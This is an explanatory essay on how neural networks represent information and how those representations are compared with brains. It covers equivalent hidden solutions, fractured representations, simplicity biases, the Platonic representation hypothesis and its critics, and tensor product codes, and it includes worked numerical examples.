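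The commentators disagree mostly about whether consciousness involves anything beyond access to a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, and on that view Claude already has many of the ingredients of consciousness. They still stress that it has no body, no lasting memory of its conversations, and probably no sense of being a continuous self. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found inside language models, but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the paper, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

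### Olah's remark about neuroscience

On 25 May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke in Vatican City at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In the published text, *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), he says his team's research into the inside of AI models finds "structures that mirror results from human neuroscience." He also mentions evidence of introspection and internal states that "functionally mirror" emotions such as joy and fear, and says he doesn't know what this means.

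Olah named no studies, but the workspace paper is an obvious candidate. It came out after the speech, but Dehaene and Naccache were already discussing a draft with Anthropic's researchers at the end of May. It supports a narrower claim than Olah's, because the J-space mirrors parts of a theory about the brain, and the paper mainly compares it with that theory's predictions.

Olah also took part in the earlier work on curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors and CLIP's concept units. These correspond more directly to recordings from neurons, but they come from networks that process images. Among the findings in language models, the sentence-selective units fit the remark most literally, because AlKhamissi and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, found them with the test neuroscientists use and showed that the models depend on them.

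## Same behaviour, different internal representations

Researchers can recover information from both a language model's sentence-selective units and a path-integrating network's grid-like units. Ablating the sentence-selective units damages the model's language, but the path-integrating network can still track position without its grid-like units. The language model's dependence on its sentence-selective units does not show how it arrives at its answers.

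Information is *readable* if a simple classifier can recover it from a network's activity on new inputs. The network *uses* the information if changing the activity that carries it changes the output in the expected way. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a standard from neuroscience under which activity counts as a representation only if it is both readable and used. This standard does not specify the network's *procedure*, which is the series of intermediate results that leads from input to output.

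### Two networks and three switches

Suppose two networks, C and D, have to report whether exactly one of two switches, X and Y, is on. A third switch, Z, is irrelevant. Each network has three hidden units that are either on (1) or off (0). In both networks, one hidden unit copies Z, but its outgoing weight is zero. The table shows the other two units.

| X | Y | C: at least one on | C: both on | D: only X on | D: only Y on | Output of C and D |
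|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network C subtracts its "both on" unit from its "at least one on" unit, while network D adds its two units. Both networks always give the correct output. Z can be read perfectly from either network, but switching off the unit that copies it has no effect, so neither network uses it. Switching off any other unit causes errors, so both networks do use the others.

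Networks C and D use different procedures. A researcher could not tell this from their outputs, but could by checking which cases fail after each ablation. Removing network C's "both on" unit makes it fail only when both switches are on, whereas no single ablation in network D affects that case.

The networks also discard different information. Network C responds the same way to X alone and Y alone, and network D responds the same way to both switches on and both off, so no map can fully convert either network's activity into the other's. The best linear map explains only a third of the variation in each of these units.

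A system can also use information that ordinary methods can't read. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates with encrypted numbers and the result makes sense only after decryption. A simple classifier could not find the original numbers, even though the computer uses them at every step. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and the need for efficiency may be one reason networks tend to have simpler codes.

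### The same function from different hidden activity

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to allow a complete description of every solution. In a two-layer linear network, a matrix of weights W₁ turns the input x into hidden activity, and a matrix W₂ turns this activity into the output y. No unit sets negative sums to zero, so only the product of the two matrices affects the output. Inserting any invertible matrix M and its inverse between the layers changes nothing:

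y = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x = W₂W₁x

A network receives two numbers and returns their sum and their difference. Its first layer is W₁ = [1 0; 0 1] and its second is W₂ = [1 1; 1 −1], with semicolons separating the rows. If M = [2 1; 1 1], then M⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]. The new first layer is MW₁ = [2 1; 1 1], and the new second layer is W₂M⁻¹ = [0 1; 2 −3].

| Input | Hidden activity before | Hidden activity after | Output of both |
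|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (2, 0) |

Before the change, the hidden responses to (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the farthest apart of any pair, at a distance of 1.41. Afterwards they are the closest pair, at a distance of 1. Representational similarity analysis with these distances gives a correlation of −0.76 between the two networks, even though they behave identically. Linear prediction would give a perfect score because a linear map can undo M.

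Networks can also have the same internal representations but compute different functions. For example, keeping W₁ and replacing W₂ with a matrix that returns the two numbers in the opposite order changes the function without changing the hidden activity.

Braun and colleagues' proof gives equations for every solution, not just those produced by this trick with M. In some solutions, the hidden units carry irrelevant parts of the input, which the second layer then cancels out. In one task, a network had to link items to their places in a hierarchy. The researchers picked a solution that performed the task perfectly even though the items' hidden responses, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant.

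### When noise or a cost on weights narrows the choice

Elephants are possible because the task alone does not penalise them. Adding a penalty on the squared weights discourages them. In the example above, the squared weights add up to 6 in the original network and 21 in the altered one. Multiplying the original network's first-layer weights by 1.19 and dividing its second-layer weights by the same factor gives the lowest possible total, 5.66. Rotating the hidden activity and adjusting the second layer to match does not change this total. Minimising the penalty therefore fixes the distances between stimuli in the hidden layer but not the tuning of individual units.

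Noise in the weights also narrows the range of solutions. Hidden activity multiplies any error in the second layer's weights, and the second layer's weights multiply any error in the first layer's, so noise affects the output least when both the activity and the second layer's weights are small. Braun and colleagues prove that, for suitably scaled noise, the best solutions are those with the smallest sum of squared hidden activity and squared second-layer weights. For the three inputs in the table, this sum is 8 before the change and 34 after it. The best solutions again have the same distances and differ only by rotations or reflections.

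These two pressures can favour different distances. In the hierarchy task, noise in the weights favoured distances that followed the hierarchy, while a penalty on the weights favoured a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs.

Noise in the *input* does not have this effect, because it passes through the product W₂W₁, which is the same however the network splits the mapping between its layers. For much the same reason, good performance on new data, even on a harder test set, cannot show which representation one of these networks has learned.

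The theorems apply only to two-layer linear networks, but simulations suggest that nonlinear networks can also change their internal representations without changing their behaviour. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activity until the responses to 1,024 images together resembled a picture of two elephants. Its predicted labels for the whole training set stayed the same. They also made changes that preserved the output exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing weight. Several of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights, as in the linear case.

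Ordinary training would not produce the elephants. The digit network started from small random weights, and its activity was organised by digit before the researchers altered it. The proof therefore does not show how often trained networks differ internally in practice. It does show that shared behaviour alone is not enough to infer a shared representation. There must also be a reason to expect the same solution, such as noisy synapses or a weight penalty.

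### Two ways to draw a skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training produces badly organised solutions. They compared networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. The picture shows the network's output across its whole range of inputs, whereas two image classifiers that agree on photographs can still disagree on more unusual inputs such as metamers. Each hidden unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture.

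One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. An evolutionary algorithm altered the weights of the networks that drew the chosen pictures and sometimes added units or connections. Visitors chose whatever interested them, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into standard layers, which preserved its computation exactly. They then gave a second network the same layers and random starting weights. After 100,000 steps of training by gradient descent to draw the same skull, it produced a picture that looks identical to the first network's.

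In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to different features, such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's hidden units show patchy, irregular patterns, and the left and right sides match only at the output.

Changing one weight at a time makes the difference visible in the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the face stays intact. In another evolved network, which draws an apple, one weight swings the stem. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually breaks the symmetry and distorts the picture in ways with no obvious meaning.

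Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts handle what could be represented once, such as the two matching halves of a face, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They expect this to hinder further learning, since learning consists of changing weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the same idea in terms of two representations that are equivalent under observation but differ under intervention.

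### Objections to the skull comparison

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network might be well organised along directions that don't line up with its units. Each layer looked only slightly tidier when viewed along its principal components, and changing weights in random directions still distorted the skull. Networks whose units simply set negative sums to zero were also disorganised.

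The cause of the difference is less clear. The evolved network started small and grew, while the trained one was dense from the start, with random weights throughout. When the researchers tried gradient descent on the evolved network's own sparse wiring, all three runs failed to reproduce the skull. Human taste also played a part, since visitors to Picbreeder tend to like symmetry, which entered the skull's ancestry long before any image resembled a skull. By the standards of the earlier inventory, people partly supplied the regularity by selecting for it. The listed training settings include neither a penalty on weights nor noise in them, the two pressures that narrow the choice of representation in Braun and colleagues' linear networks.

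The evidence also consists mainly of pictures judged by eye, for a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples of weight changes to print, although they say these are broadly representative, and they have published the full set.

The largest gap in the evidence is between these networks and large models. A network that draws one skull has no other skulls to learn from, whereas a language model learns from many examples of the same regularity. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, but leave that experiment to future work. Their evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake.

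Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture could persist beneath correct answers, as it does in the network trained to draw the skull. That is possible, but if the hypothesis is compatible with correct answers, wrong answers are only weak evidence for it. A model with a single mechanism for addition could also fail the question about chickens because it misread it. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internal workings that found collections of narrow rules for arithmetic and for the board game Othello. These are better evidence of fracture, although they don't establish that training could have reached a tidier solution.

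*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) defines a score for how fractured a model's representation of a single concept is. The method divides the data into groups, finds the direction in activity that corresponds to a change in the concept within one group, and tests whether this direction also works in each of the others. The score is the share of ordered pairs of groups in which the direction from the first works no better than chance in the second. With four groups there are 12 such pairs, so three failures give 0.25. A small sample can make real transfer statistically undetectable, and the score then counts it as fracture.

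A later experiment casts doubt on whether open-ended search is necessary. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes training a second network to compress the hidden activity of the original network, which was rewarded when that activity was easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced a butterfly network with much more regular hidden patterns. This is not very surprising, since the reward favours regularity.

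Their result on division is more informative. They trained a transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, a task on which networks often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With the extra reward, the transformer typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new examples as it did with a penalty on weights alone. This suggests that regular activity can help learning, at least in a small and very regular domain. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on the skull paper, so this result isn't an independent test of that paper.

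### Simple features take up more of the activity

A network can also use two features equally and represent one far more strongly than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value of one particular entry, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. It learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists.

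In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in activity and the hard one about 5%, yet the network used both. Pushing the activity along the easy feature's direction reversed the answer about that feature for every test list without changing any answer about the hard one. Pushing along the hard feature's direction did the same for the hard feature, and a much smaller push was enough.

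The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. Networks can also compute hard features in more ways, as networks C and D illustrate, and this can spread the activity for those features over more directions. The gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for both factors.

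Rare features also accounted for less of the network's activity than common ones, even when the network had learned both. The bias towards simple features had exceptions. Some convolutional networks in the study represented shape more strongly than colour, although shape was harder to learn. Certain training settings also slightly reversed the bias in the small networks.

### What this does to comparisons with brains

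Similarity scores depend mostly on how much activity varies, so strongly represented features dominate them. For example, if a model represents an easy feature as +3 or −3 along one direction and a hard feature as +1 or −1 along another, the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variation. We can compare this model with two imaginary brain areas, one that represents only the easy feature and one that represents only the hard one, using representational similarity analysis on all four combinations of the features. The model shares one feature with each area, but its correlation is above 0.99 with the first and −0.44 with the second.

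Lampinen and colleagues found the same distortion in trained networks. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained only on hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this could help explain why such different architectures match brain recordings about equally well, since simple features may dominate the representations in all these architectures.

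Fitting a linear map solves only part of the problem. The map can amplify a feature that is weak in the model, but if the feature is also weak in the brain, a model without it scores almost as well. A feature that accounts for 5% of the variation in a recording can add at most five percentage points to the score, however much the animal depends on it.

Noise ceilings have a related weakness when researchers estimate them by predicting one person's brain activity from another's. If networks C and D were two people, each would explain a third of the variation in the other's working units, and that third would become the ceiling. The remaining two thirds would count as noise, even though it is part of how each network solves the task.

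Nobody yet knows whether brains have the same biases. If they do, ablation would only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to ablate by looking for strong signals first. They could confirm that a strong feature matters and still miss a weak one that matters just as much. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing behaviour as completely as possible, to reveal which parts the known features don't explain.

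### The microprocessor as a test animal

Such methods are hard to check on brains because nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried standard analyses on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

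Disabling the transistors one at a time made no difference for 1,565 of them and stopped all three games for 1,560. The other 385 affected only some of the games. These transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as those that add numbers, which a particular game happens to need while it starts, so it would be a mistake to call any of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The ablations showed which transistors each game depended on, but not what those transistors do.

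Tuning was more misleading. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, and their tuning curves looked much like those of neurons. But none of the five transistors that Jonas and Kording show as examples is directly involved in setting that brightness. These transistors' tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain recordings but were by-products of the computation. Another method infers that one region influences a second if the first's past activity predicts the second's. It found some real connections and missed others. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six components worked better, because some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals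 are important, but identifying them does not show that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result.

The chip is an imperfect substitute for a brain. It has much less redundancy, its parts are nearly identical, and people designed it. Jonas and Kording tested it only during start-up, and suggest that the ablations would have been more informative if it had repeated a single operation. None of this accounts for the failure, since they had a complete wiring diagram, perfect recordings and precise ablations, which neuroscientists rarely have.

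A stricter standard for understanding a part is to describe its inputs, outputs and operation so accurately that a synthetic replacement would work. Nick Cammarata and colleagues came close to this with their hand-built curve detectors. To build them, they had to work out the procedure for detecting curves, because a list of the curves each unit preferred would not have been enough.

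## The argument that different learners reach the same representation

Neuroscientists have no equivalent of the microprocessor's wiring diagram to check their conclusions against, so they often look for agreement between systems instead. If a brain and several unrelated networks all develop the same feature, it probably isn't an accident of any one of them. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

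1. Brains and artificial networks face the same problem.
2. Hard problems have few good solutions.
3. Learning finds those solutions.
4. Similarity measures can detect when two systems have found the same solution.
5. Therefore, a feature that brains and networks share reflects the problem, or the world behind it, and not the learner.

If this is right, the differences between neurons and artificial units matter much less than they seem to, because both would arrive at the same representation.

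### Universality, contravariance and the Platonic hypothesis

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, who were tracing circuits in image classifiers, proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called this *universality* and presented it as speculative. Edge, curve and high-low frequency detectors appear in many architectures, which supports the claim but doesn't explain why the same detectors form.

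Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins offer an explanation called the *contravariance principle*. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the idea that an easy goal has many solutions and a challenging goal comparatively few. For example, a network that only has to tell day from night can use brightness, the colour of the sky or lit street lamps. None of these is enough for a network that has to name a thousand kinds of object.

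Huh and colleagues make the boldest claim, that networks trained on different data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which here are pictures and text. They expect convergence to increase with scale, because training on more tasks rules out more representations, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

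For each captioned picture, Huh and colleagues list the pictures closest to it in a vision model's activity, then the captions closest to its caption in a language model's activity. The score is the average share of items that appear in both lists. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, including vision models that had never received text. The score reached 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared items in lists of ten. Two unrelated models would share about 0.1 items on average if there were 1,000 pictures, so the agreement is above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

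They also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Certain contrastive networks learn activity in which the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant, their *pointwise mutual information*:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose snow appears 10% of the time, mountains 20%, and both together 8%. If they were independent, they would appear together 2% of the time, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 8%/2%, or about 1.39. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared a picture or a description, the pictures would occur together with the same probabilities as the descriptions. Networks trained on either pictures or text would then learn the same similarities.

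Real pictures and captions don't correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys a belief in freedom of speech, and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. They suggest a weaker version of the argument, in which two models agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information. Colour comes closer to the ideal case, because the similarities between colours that models learn from photographs and from text both roughly match those people perceive.

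### Do brains and networks face the same problem?

The Platonic hypothesis also makes a prediction about brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if larger and better-trained models approach an ideal representation of reality, and brains have this representation too, then greater size and better training should each make a model more brain-like.

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied these factors separately in DINOv3, a Meta vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images. They trained eight versions from scratch, then used a fitted linear map to predict eight people's fMRI responses to photographs. The scores are correlations between predicted and actual responses, averaged over many places in the brain.

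| Factor | Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Largest model, before and after training | 0.03 and 0.09 |
| Size | 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters | 0.096 and 0.107 |
| Kind of images | Everyday photographs against satellite or cell images, 10 million of each | Higher for everyday photographs |

All three factors mattered, as the hypothesis predicts. But using about 50 times as many parameters raised the score by only 0.011, while training roughly tripled it. The rows aren't fully comparable. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, has a lower reported score than the smallest, possibly because the averages cover different parts of the brain.

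The comparison of image types gives the most direct evidence on whether brains and networks face the same problem. Raugel and colleagues trained three networks with the same architecture, learning objective and number of images, using everyday photographs for one, satellite images for another and cell images for the third. Training on satellite or cell images made the networks more brain-like, so some of the resemblance requires only what these images share with everyday scenes. Everyday photographs produced a better match, even in V1, so the resemblance also depends partly on training the network on the kind of images people see.

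The match also developed earlier in regions near V1 than in regions further away. The time it took to reach half its final strength had a correlation of 0.91 with distance from V1. Regions that expand most between infancy and adulthood matched late too. This could mean that some representations are harder for any system to learn, whether brain or network. But Raugel and colleagues compared the networks only with adult brains, so they haven't shown that children acquire the representations in the same order. They also used one family of models with one learning objective, so they didn't test the effect of the brain's other tasks, such as guiding movement.

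In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) doubt that all systems have the same problem to solve. *Umwelt* is a term from biology for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not red, and a bee with more neurons would still not need a human's representation of a flower. On this view, two systems develop similar representations to the extent that their senses, goals, resources and experience overlap.

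### Few solutions, or similar learners?

Adding a task can remove solutions but never add any, so contravariance holds for what networks do. It is less secure for their internal activity, because Braun and colleagues' linear networks could produce the same output with different hidden activity, however many tasks that output served. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on a bias towards simple solutions to narrow the possibilities.

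If networks reach the same representation because they all tend towards simple solutions, then the similarity reflects a property of the learners as well as the problem, which weakens the argument's conclusion. In Braun and colleagues' networks, a weight penalty fixed the distances between stimuli, but the researchers had to add that penalty. Brains could tend towards a different kind of solution, or what counts as simple could differ for them.

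Learning a task does not guarantee a particular feature either. Thousands of networks learned to track position without developing grid cells. Huh and colleagues' argument about model size also assumes that there is one best representation. If several are equally good, larger models could find different ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger or better-performing models have more similar representations. Among 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. But Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, found no such trend when they looked at individual dimensions. For each of 162 vision models, they calculated the similarities between its representations of 22,248 pictures of objects, and described those similarities with 50 dimensions.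 They then scored each dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in the other models. A model's average score had almost no correlation with its size (0.08) or its accuracy on a standard classification test (−0.04).

The training task seemed to matter more. Twenty-five networks, each trained on a single visual task such as removing noise or estimating depth, all scored well below the typical model. Among them, those trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. This fits contravariance fairly well, since a narrow task leaves a network more freedom in how to solve it. It also fits a less interesting explanation, that most of the other models learned to do something similar to object recognition.

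Bosch and colleagues argue that researchers have sampled a very small range of learners. People chose what to photograph, named the categories and designed the architectures, sometimes with the visual system in mind. Huh and colleagues also list this as a limitation, since developers often want models to perform as people do. Mahner and colleagues compared four networks that differed only in their training images. The one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106.

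On the Platonic view, differences between good models should shrink as the models improve. Bosch and colleagues expect many differences to be systematic and to remain. They note that image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and that species also differ. Mantis shrimps, for example, have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while humans have three.

The examples from biology are convincing evidence against the claim that all good systems become alike, but a defender of the Platonic hypothesis could reply that no animal has had enough data or capacity to test that hypothesis. The Umwelt hypothesis includes such a broad list of constraints that almost any agreement between systems can count as the result of some overlap. It would be easier to test if researchers named the relevant constraints in advance, predicted which networks would agree, and then trained them on,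 say, echolocation or smell.

### The dimensions that networks share with brains

In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Zirui Chen and Michael Bonner asked whether the parts of a representation that networks share are also the parts that match the brain. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions, each a principal component of one layer's activity. One set of networks differed only in random starting weights, another in architecture and a third in training task.

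They used the activity of each of the other networks in the set to predict each dimension's responses to new pictures. A dimension's universality is the median correlation between these predictions and its actual responses. They then scored its similarity to the brain by predicting the same dimension from the fMRI responses of eight people.

Most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, but a few scored high on both, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.61 to 0.68, depending on the set of networks. Part of this correlation arises because strong components are easier to predict from anything, but after controlling for the components' rank, it was still 0.29 to 0.40. The dimensions shared by untrained networks matched the brain much less well, so the closest matches came from learning.

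This is good evidence that similarity measures detect something real, but they may depend on only a small part of each network. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA score with the visual cortex hardly fell, and on average it rose slightly in the trained networks. Networks can therefore score highly and still differ greatly in everything else they represent.

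*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) reports that the brain's responses to natural scenes vary along a very large number of dimensions, far more than five or ten, with variance declining steadily over nearly four orders of magnitude. These dimensions also correspond across people, so they aren't just noise. Two systems could agree on the strongest few dimensions and still differ on many weaker ones that people share.

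A universal dimension doesn't have to describe the world in any deep sense. Chen and Bonner point out that networks all trained to count red pixels would share a dimension that is useless for most other purposes. In their main comparisons, the networks within each set were trained on the same images, so shared data could explain some of the agreement. In a preliminary test, networks trained on different collections, including faces, objects and places, still shared some dimensions, and these again matched the brain best. But all the collections were photographs, so the test can't show whether the shared dimensions reflect the structure of the world or the way people photograph it.

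### How much convergence survives stricter tests

The evidence that vision and language models agree depends heavily on the measure. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons why larger models can appear more alike. First, CKA is biased towards high scores for unrelated populations when they have many units. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances to match by luck. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

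To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which item in one model goes with which item in the other, then repeat the comparison, including the search for the best layers. They count only the similarity that exceeds what shuffling usually produces. After this correction, the trend towards convergence mostly disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. Agreement remained about which items are close neighbours, but not about the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other.

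An invented example shows how different these measures can be. Two models each place six items on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

Each item's nearest neighbour is the same in both models, so a measure that compares only nearest neighbours gives a perfect score. But animals are closer to vehicles in the first model and closer to fruit in the second, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is only 0.04. Both models place cats near dogs, but this is a much weaker result than sharing a model of reality.

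*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that even neighbour agreement falls as the number of items grows while the number of neighbours stays fixed. In a small collection, the closest picture to a beagle may be any other dog, but a large collection contains many beagles, so agreement depends on which of them each model places closest together. Vision and language models agreed with each other almost as much as models of the same kind did on coarse distinctions, but not on the order of items within a class. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to a point.

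Recent studies disagree about whether language models still become more like vision models as they improve. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the trend levels off for recent models, while *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that it continues if the captions are clean and informative. The 2026 paper also finds that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than models explicitly trained to match pictures with text, though still much less than two vision models or two language models do. Caption quality could explain part of the disagreement between the studies. Its effect also fits the weaker version of the hypothesis, since a poor caption gives the language model less information about the picture.

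*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) goes further and argues that no linear map can fully align vision with language. Things that look alike may have little in common in text, and vice versa, so more data or larger models shouldn't remove the mismatch. Huh and colleagues cite work in which a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them. These results are compatible because a useful description needs only some of the information in a picture.

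Other evidence still supports partial convergence. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) lets several captions match one picture and several pictures match one caption, and reports that vision and language models agree on distinctions people also make. Together, the tests support convergence on broad groupings of familiar things much better than convergence on one complete representation.

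Some critics accept the measurements but reject the Platonic interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the statistical structure of reality isn't itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. This objection seems partly about wording, since a representation could still describe that structure more and more accurately. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the harder problem that agreement between two models doesn't determine what either of them represents, and some of it may come from accidental correlations. Without an independent criterion for what a representation is about, agreement between models isn't enough to show that they represent the world.

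### Symbolic structure in different architectures

Networks can also converge in how they combine information, regardless of which pictures they treat as similar. To distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", a network has to represent the words and their order. Adding one vector per word would give the same total for both sentences.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks solve this with a *tensor product representation*, which pairs each item with its position:

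E = W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is the vector for an item and r_i is the vector for its position. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b convert the sum into the network's activity, for example by rotating, stretching and shifting it. In a simple case, the letters A, B and C have the codes 1, 2 and 3, and the first and second positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). "CA" is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), and "AC" is (1, 3).

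McCoy and colleagues trained four architectures to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters, with ten networks for each combination. They fitted the formula to each network's internal code for a list, then replaced that code with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network. When the formula gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the networks still got the whole answer right in at least 97% of new cases, on average, for every architecture and task. A formula without positions did badly. A formula that defined positions by their neighbouring letters also did worse than the two-ended one, even though it had 729 positions rather than 21, so a larger number of adjustable values doesn't explain the two-ended formula's success.

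Replacing the code is a stricter test than a similarity score, because the network has to perform its task with the substitute. The results also support the idea that the task shapes the representation. The formula without positions worked well when the task was to sort letters alphabetically, where their original order is irrelevant.

The architecture still had some influence. Counting from the left usually fitted copying networks better, and counting from the right usually fitted reversing networks better, but some architectures were exceptions. The two-ended formula can imitate either code, so its success across the networks doesn't mean that they all used the same code. The tasks require information about the letters and their positions, so the informative result is that such a simple formula could describe how the networks combined the two.

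The same approach worked in seven large language models. When the researchers edited a model's activity for the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" to the other noun, the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. The formula also described words in grammatical positions missing from the data used to fit it, which suggests the models combine words and positions systematically.

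McCoy and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people also encode letter positions from both ends when they spell. This parallel in behaviour doesn't show that neurons combine letters and positions by this formula. To find out, researchers would need to record brain activity while people or animals handled such sequences, then test the formula on new combinations, because many different codes could fit a few familiar lists. A stricter test would change the activity and check whether behaviour changed as predicted, as it did in the language models.

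### Is a brain-like network easier to interpret?

Brain resemblance makes a network easier to interpret only if people can understand the brain-like parts and those parts account for much of what the network does. Mahner and colleagues provide evidence for the first condition. They showed people the 64 pictures that scored highest on a dimension and asked what the pictures had in common. People found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkey inferotemporal cortex, with a correlation of 0.74.

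The second requirement has less support. Removing a model-specific dimension worsened the description of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. Someone who understood only the universal dimensions would therefore miss much of what the model represents. Mahner and colleagues also didn't test which dimensions the models use to produce their outputs, and labelling a dimension "animals" doesn't explain how a network recognises an animal.

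Some brain-like features make networks harder to interpret. The Cambridge networks were more brain-like than their baseline partly because their units mixed several variables, while the baseline's more specialised units would have been easier to label. A wiring penalty can produce visible modules that make a network easier to interpret, but they would help just as much if brains had no modules. Researchers who want an interpretable network can test for that directly, for example by checking whether people can use a proposed explanation of the network to predict its errors.

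### Do neuroscience methods carry over?

A method from neuroscience will work on a network if the network meets the method's assumptions, and overall resemblance to a brain doesn't guarantee that. For example, averaging the activity of neighbouring units is useful only if neighbours respond alike. Selecting units by comparing two conditions assumes that a task depends mainly on particular units. Such comparisons found units that language models need for language, but they were much less reliable for mathematics and social reasoning.

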